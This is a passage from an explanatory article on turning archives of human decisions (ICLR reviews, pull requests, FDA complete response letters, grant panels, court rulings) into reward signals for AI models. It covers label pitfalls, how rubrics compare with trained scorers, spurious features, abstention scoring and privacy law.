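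| Pull requests | Yes, in public projects | Clearly so for about a third | Partly | Sometimes | Known; not random | Tests, if someone runs them | Yes, in the first version | Fair |

The reasons for the overall judgments, starting with the most usable archive:

- Conferences: ICLR publishes refused papers along with the reviews behind each decision, although a second committee would reverse many of them.
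- Patents: an examiner's letter names the claim, the legal ground and the earlier document, whereas "abandoned" may only mean that nobody paid a fee.
- Courts: judgments explain why one side won, but most disputes never reach one, and the judge has usually written the facts after deciding.
- Pull requests: anyone can run the code whatever the maintainers decided, but the repository's habits predict a merge better than the content does.
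- Journals: the label ranks the journal, and the archive contains no rejected work.
- Loans: nobody knows whether the refused applicants would have repaid.
- Rulemaking comments: within a docket, a trained model could not tell the comments that preceded a change from the others.

These archives most often lack records of what happened after a decision. A developer building a reward signal from them can't tell whether a rejection was a mistake unless someone can run the code or another venue publishes the paper.

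### Choosing between a program, a rubric and a trained scorer

Once the labels are in order, the builder has to choose what kind of scorer to make from them. Spangher and colleagues compared three kinds across 28 tasks. The first uses only programs, which check things like whether tests pass or how long a text is. The second adds written criteria, which a language model applies to each text. The third, the full model, is a language model trained on the texts and their labels, with or without the criteria scores, whichever works better.

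The amount by which the full model's AUC exceeds 0.5 serves as an estimate of how much of the preference anyone could predict from the text. For the question of whether an agency responded to a comment, the three AUCs are 0.711, 0.791 and 0.832:

- predictable signal = 0.832 − 0.5 = 0.332
- share captured by programs = (0.711 − 0.5) / 0.332 = 64%
- share captured by programs and criteria = (0.791 − 0.5) / 0.332 = 88%

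The criteria add 24 percentage points to what programs can check, which the paper calls the verifiability gap. The last 12% is the articulability gap, which the full model can predict without it being covered by the criteria.

Programs and criteria together captured at least 85% of the signal in software, mathematics, journalism and law, and 61% to 85% in humour, fiction and peer review. These figures summarize whole fields, and single tasks can fall outside them. Programs alone captured 13% to 80%, depending on the task.

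| Outcome | Kind of label | Programs | Programs and criteria | Full model | Share captured by programs and criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press release picked up | Verdict | 0.653 | 0.749 | 0.774 | 91% |
| Agency responded | Verdict | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 88% |
| Rule changed | Expert pick | 0.591 | 0.616 | 0.636 | 85% |
| Pull request merged | Verdict | 0.550 | 0.638 | 0.692 | 72% |
| ICLR talk or spotlight | Expert pick | 0.531 | 0.589 | 0.639 | 64% |
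| ICLR acceptance | Verdict | – | 0.668 | 0.777 | 61% |
| ICLR citation rank | Community vote | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
| Story upvotes | Community vote | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |

Criteria capture 85% of the signal on rule changes, but there is little signal to capture, since the full model's AUC is only 0.636. The full model for pull requests is provisional, and it still predicts worse than the repository's merge rate alone. Patents are missing because Spangher and colleagues withdrew the task over leaked examiner citations.

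Across the 28 tasks, expert picks were the easiest to capture in words and community votes the hardest, with gatekeepers' verdicts in between. The gap also tended to be wider where more people took part in each judgment (rank correlation 0.46). One explanation is that a jury, unlike people who upvote, has to defend its choices, which favours standards that people can state.

The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Within ICLR, the three kinds of label differ by only six percentage points. Expert picks were hard for any scorer to predict, so there was less for the criteria to miss. The sorting is also debatable, because a rule change counts as an expert pick even though agencies don't choose winning comments from a pool.

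#### How much of the trained scorer's lead is real

Some of the full model's advantage comes from features that have little to do with merit, so it is a weaker reason to train a scorer on the labels than it looks. For ICLR acceptance, Spangher and colleagues listed 43 such features, including English grammar errors, a link to a code repository in the abstract, and frequent passive sentences. When they removed everything in the full model's score that these features could predict, its AUC fell from 0.777 to 0.654, slightly below the criteria's 0.668.

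The correction is harsh because it also removes real quality that correlates with a listed feature, as when careful authors may make fewer slips. Still, the full model no longer beat the criteria in ten of the thirteen corrected tasks. Citations and story upvotes were among the exceptions, at 0.773 and 0.737 after correction.

The amount of training data also matters. For bounties on two question-and-answer forums, a full model trained on an eighth of the data gave no measurable gain over the criteria alone, while one trained on all of it gave a gain of 0.006 to 0.013. Rubrics can be very quick to produce by comparison. On upvotes for jokes, eight criteria that a language model wrote and revised in four minutes reached 0.678, while a bank of 74 criteria reached 0.689.

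Small differences in AUC can still matter when a scorer is used to pick one text from a group. Spangher and colleagues took groups of human-written texts, some of which people had chosen, and checked how often each scorer's top-scored text was one of those. The full model did better in 13 of 16 tasks. Its hit rate was 11 percentage points higher for ICLR acceptance and 17 points higher for citations. On the mathematics forum, accepted answers had a smaller articulability gap than votes but a larger loss from choosing by criteria (about 7 points, compared with 1 for votes), because the competing answers scored closer together. This test treats the recorded choices as correct, so learning a shortcut in them also raises a scorer's hit rate.

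Spangher and colleagues recommend rubrics where the gap is small and more caution where it is large. For a reward, it makes sense to start with a rubric and use programs to veto definite faults such as broken tests. A trained scorer is worth adding if the archive is large and the scorer's lead remains after both a group split and a correction like the one above. By that standard, a trained scorer is justified for ICLR's citation labels but not yet for its acceptance labels.

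### Drug refusals and completed trials

When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides not to approve a drug, it sends the company a *complete response letter* listing the deficiencies. The agency used to publish these letters only for drugs that it later approved. On 10 July 2025 it put more than 200 of them into one database. Eglovitch (2025), in *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*, reports that all the letters were for products that have since been approved, and that most of the letters were already public. If a builder labelled this batch 0, every negative example would be a product that was eventually approved.

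In September 2025 FDA added 89 letters for pending or withdrawn applications, which are closer to the missing negatives, and promised to release new letters promptly. It stopped publishing letters in April 2026, after a law firm filed a petition on behalf of an unnamed drug company. According to Fierce Biotech (2026), it posted 14 more on 10 July. IntuitionLabs, a vendor, counted 458 letters in the database in August. On 2 October, FDA's *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026) restated the agency's commitment to openness about its decisions. Less than six weeks later, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported that publication seemed to have stopped again. Because the gaps in the archive depend on policy, a builder can't treat the published letters as a sample of all refusals.

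The label is also milder than "refused" suggests. FDA's *Complete Response Letters* explains that the agency sends a letter when it will not approve an application "in its current form", and that the letter may recommend next steps. HMP Global Learning Network's *FDA Publishes 200+ Complete Response Letters to Increase Transparency* lists manufacturing deficiencies among the common reasons for these letters. An effective drug can therefore get a 0 because of a problem at the factory.

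The reasons in the FDA's letters are the valuable part, and companies' announcements are a poor substitute for them. Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response* describes a 2015 analysis in which FDA researchers compared 61 letters with the companies' press releases about them. The letters contained 687 reasons, and the press releases reflected 93 of them. Someone building a reward signal from the press releases would have missed 86% of the reasons, probably including the most damaging ones.

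The agency keeps the application itself confidential, along with most of the trial data, so a model would receive the objections without the work they apply to. A model could learn from the letters which deficiencies the regulator raises and how it words them, but the letters can't be used to train a scorer that reads an application and predicts the decision.

Trial registries hold many more records, but their status codes only describe how far a study got. On ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry, "completed" means the study ended normally, and "terminated" means it stopped early and will not resume. A completed trial may find that the drug does no better than a placebo, while a trial can be terminated because the drug works so well that withholding it from the comparison group would be wrong. Labelling completed trials 1 and terminated trials 0 would get both cases backwards. The registry's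 results section is a better source, though many trials stop for lack of money or volunteers and never produce a usable result.

### Grant proposals

Grant funders record every submission, score it and write down their reasons, but they usually publish only the awards. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), for example, lists the projects it funds and keeps unsuccessful applications confidential.

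The decisions are noisy too. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier and colleagues (2018) asked 43 reviewers to assess 25 applications and found essentially no agreement on their quality. All 25 had eventually won funding, some only after resubmission. The study therefore shows that reviewers can't rank good proposals consistently, but not whether they would agree about bad ones.

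Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011), in *Funding grant proposals for scientific research*, had the panel scores for 2,705 Australian health proposals, including the unsuccessful ones. They resampled the panel members' scores to see how often chance would change the result. About 9% of the proposals won funding every time, 61% never did, and 29% sometimes did. Of the 620 proposals that the funder had supported, 365 were in this last group. Refusals were much more stable, so the most reliable labels in a grant archive may be those on the rejected proposals, which are confidential.

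A grant decision also depends on the budget. If a panel ranks 100 proposals and there is money for 20, the proposal ranked 18th is labeled 1. If there were money for only 15, the same proposal with the same score would be labeled 0. The panel's score is a better label than the award because it doesn't depend on the budget.

Grant records are better than loan records for tracking later outcomes. Refused applicants often continue their research and publish, so a researcher with the funder's internal records can follow both funded and refused applicants. In *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, Jacob and Lefgren (2011) compared applicants just above and just below the NIH's funding line and estimated that a grant led to about one additional publication over five years, an increase of 7%. This estimate measures the effect of the funding rather than the quality of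 the proposals.

Some funders, including the Swiss National Science Foundation, draw lots between proposals that their panels can't choose between. This assigns funding for those proposals at random, and lending records lack such random assignment. A funder that shared its refused proposals with researchers under a confidentiality agreement could offer a better archive than any in the table.

### Building a reward from an archive

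The order of the steps matters, because an error in the labels distorts every test that comes after it.

1. *Map the codes.* For each status code, write down what happened, who acted, and whether anyone judged the merits. Then read a random sample of cases for each code. If 20 cases contain no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 14% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval). With 100 clean cases the limit falls to 3%.

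2. *Drop undecided cases.* Remove pending, withdrawn and incomplete submissions, but count them by year and leave out recent years in which many cases are still open.

3. *Date the inputs.* Use the version of the text that the decider first received. Remove anything that somebody wrote during or after the decision, such as amended claims, a judge's account of the facts, or a notice that a bot merged the code.

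4. *Test what metadata alone predicts.* Train a simple model on the group, the date, the decider and the length, without the text. If it does about as well as the model that reads the text, the label mostly reflects the circumstances of the submission.

Some artefacts are in the text itself, and no single test finds them all. Spangher and colleagues planted one by adding a footnote mark to 55% of the popular jokes and 15% of the others, so that the mark alone predicted popularity with an AUC of 0.70. A classifier that used short strings of characters detected the mark, but shuffling the words of each joke, a standard check for superficial cues, did not. In pull-request titles, the same kind of classifier found the marker for unfinished work but missed the bot-merge notice, which appeared in only 85 of 141,644 titles.

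5. *Split by group and time.* Test on later cases from groups that the model has not seen, and calculate the AUC within each group as well as overall. If the within-group figure is close to 0.5, don't use the label to compare outputs for the same task.

6. *Prefer reasons to verdicts.* Reward the model for finding the objection that the decider raised and the evidence for it. Don't treat silence as approval. An objection missing from the record should earn nothing unless a person has confirmed that it is wrong, in which case it can carry a penalty.

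7. *Let the model abstain.* Give 1 for a correct prediction, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for "unsure". With a probability *p* of being right, answering has an expected reward of

   p − 3 · (1 − p) = 4p − 3

   This is positive only when *p* is above 0.75. A larger penalty raises the threshold.

In reinforcement learning, a weak model may start answering "unsure" every time, because that is always safe, and stop learning. Training on the labels first, then raising the penalty gradually, should make this less likely. If the scorer abstains when judging new text for a writing model, that comparison is left out of the training batch.

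Gong and colleagues propose a similar division of labour for research ideas, in which the model handles the cases where it is confident and people review the rest. Confidence should be based on each model's probabilities, checked against held-out records, because agreement between models is a poor guide to accuracy. In their study, the tuned management models agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.50 to 0.60, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 among the human raters, but the best model was right on only 59% of the pitches.

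### Access, privacy and legal limits

Copyright and licences can limit how a model builder may use a public record, even though anyone can read it. US court opinions are not copyrighted, but most journal articles are. Public code usually comes with a licence. Some licences require attribution, and lawyers disagree about whether licence terms apply to training a model.

Confidentiality removes information selectively. US law protects the trade secrets in drug applications, so FDA has to redact each letter before releasing it. Life Science Leader quotes former commissioner Scott Gottlieb as saying that the staff time needed for redaction, more than industry's objections, had kept the agency from publishing the letters earlier. FDA has traditionally treated even the existence of an application as confidential. Fierce Biotech reports that the agency has proposed a rule to end that presumption.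 The change would at least let a builder count the missing cases.

Personal data raises a different conflict, because the facts that would best explain a decision, such as a credit score or a defendant's history, are often the ones that identify someone. The public mortgage file leaves out credit scores for that reason. European data-protection law still applies to personal data after publication, so a builder who downloads rulings that name the parties needs a legal basis for using them. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from discriminating by race or sex, so a model that has learned past lenders' preferences is a legal risk to any lender that uses it.

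France's justice reform act of March 2019 opened court decisions to reuse but prohibits anyone from reusing the identity data of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices. Violations are punishable by up to five years in prison. The Constitutional Council upheld the rule, accepting that such profiling could put pressure on judges or lead litigants to seek out a favourable court.

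The rule protects judges but makes bias in the labels harder to detect. A builder can still train on who won a French case, but may not calculate how lenient each judge is. The ban concerns the identities of individuals, so comparing whole courts appears to remain lawful, though it would miss any differences between judges on the same court.
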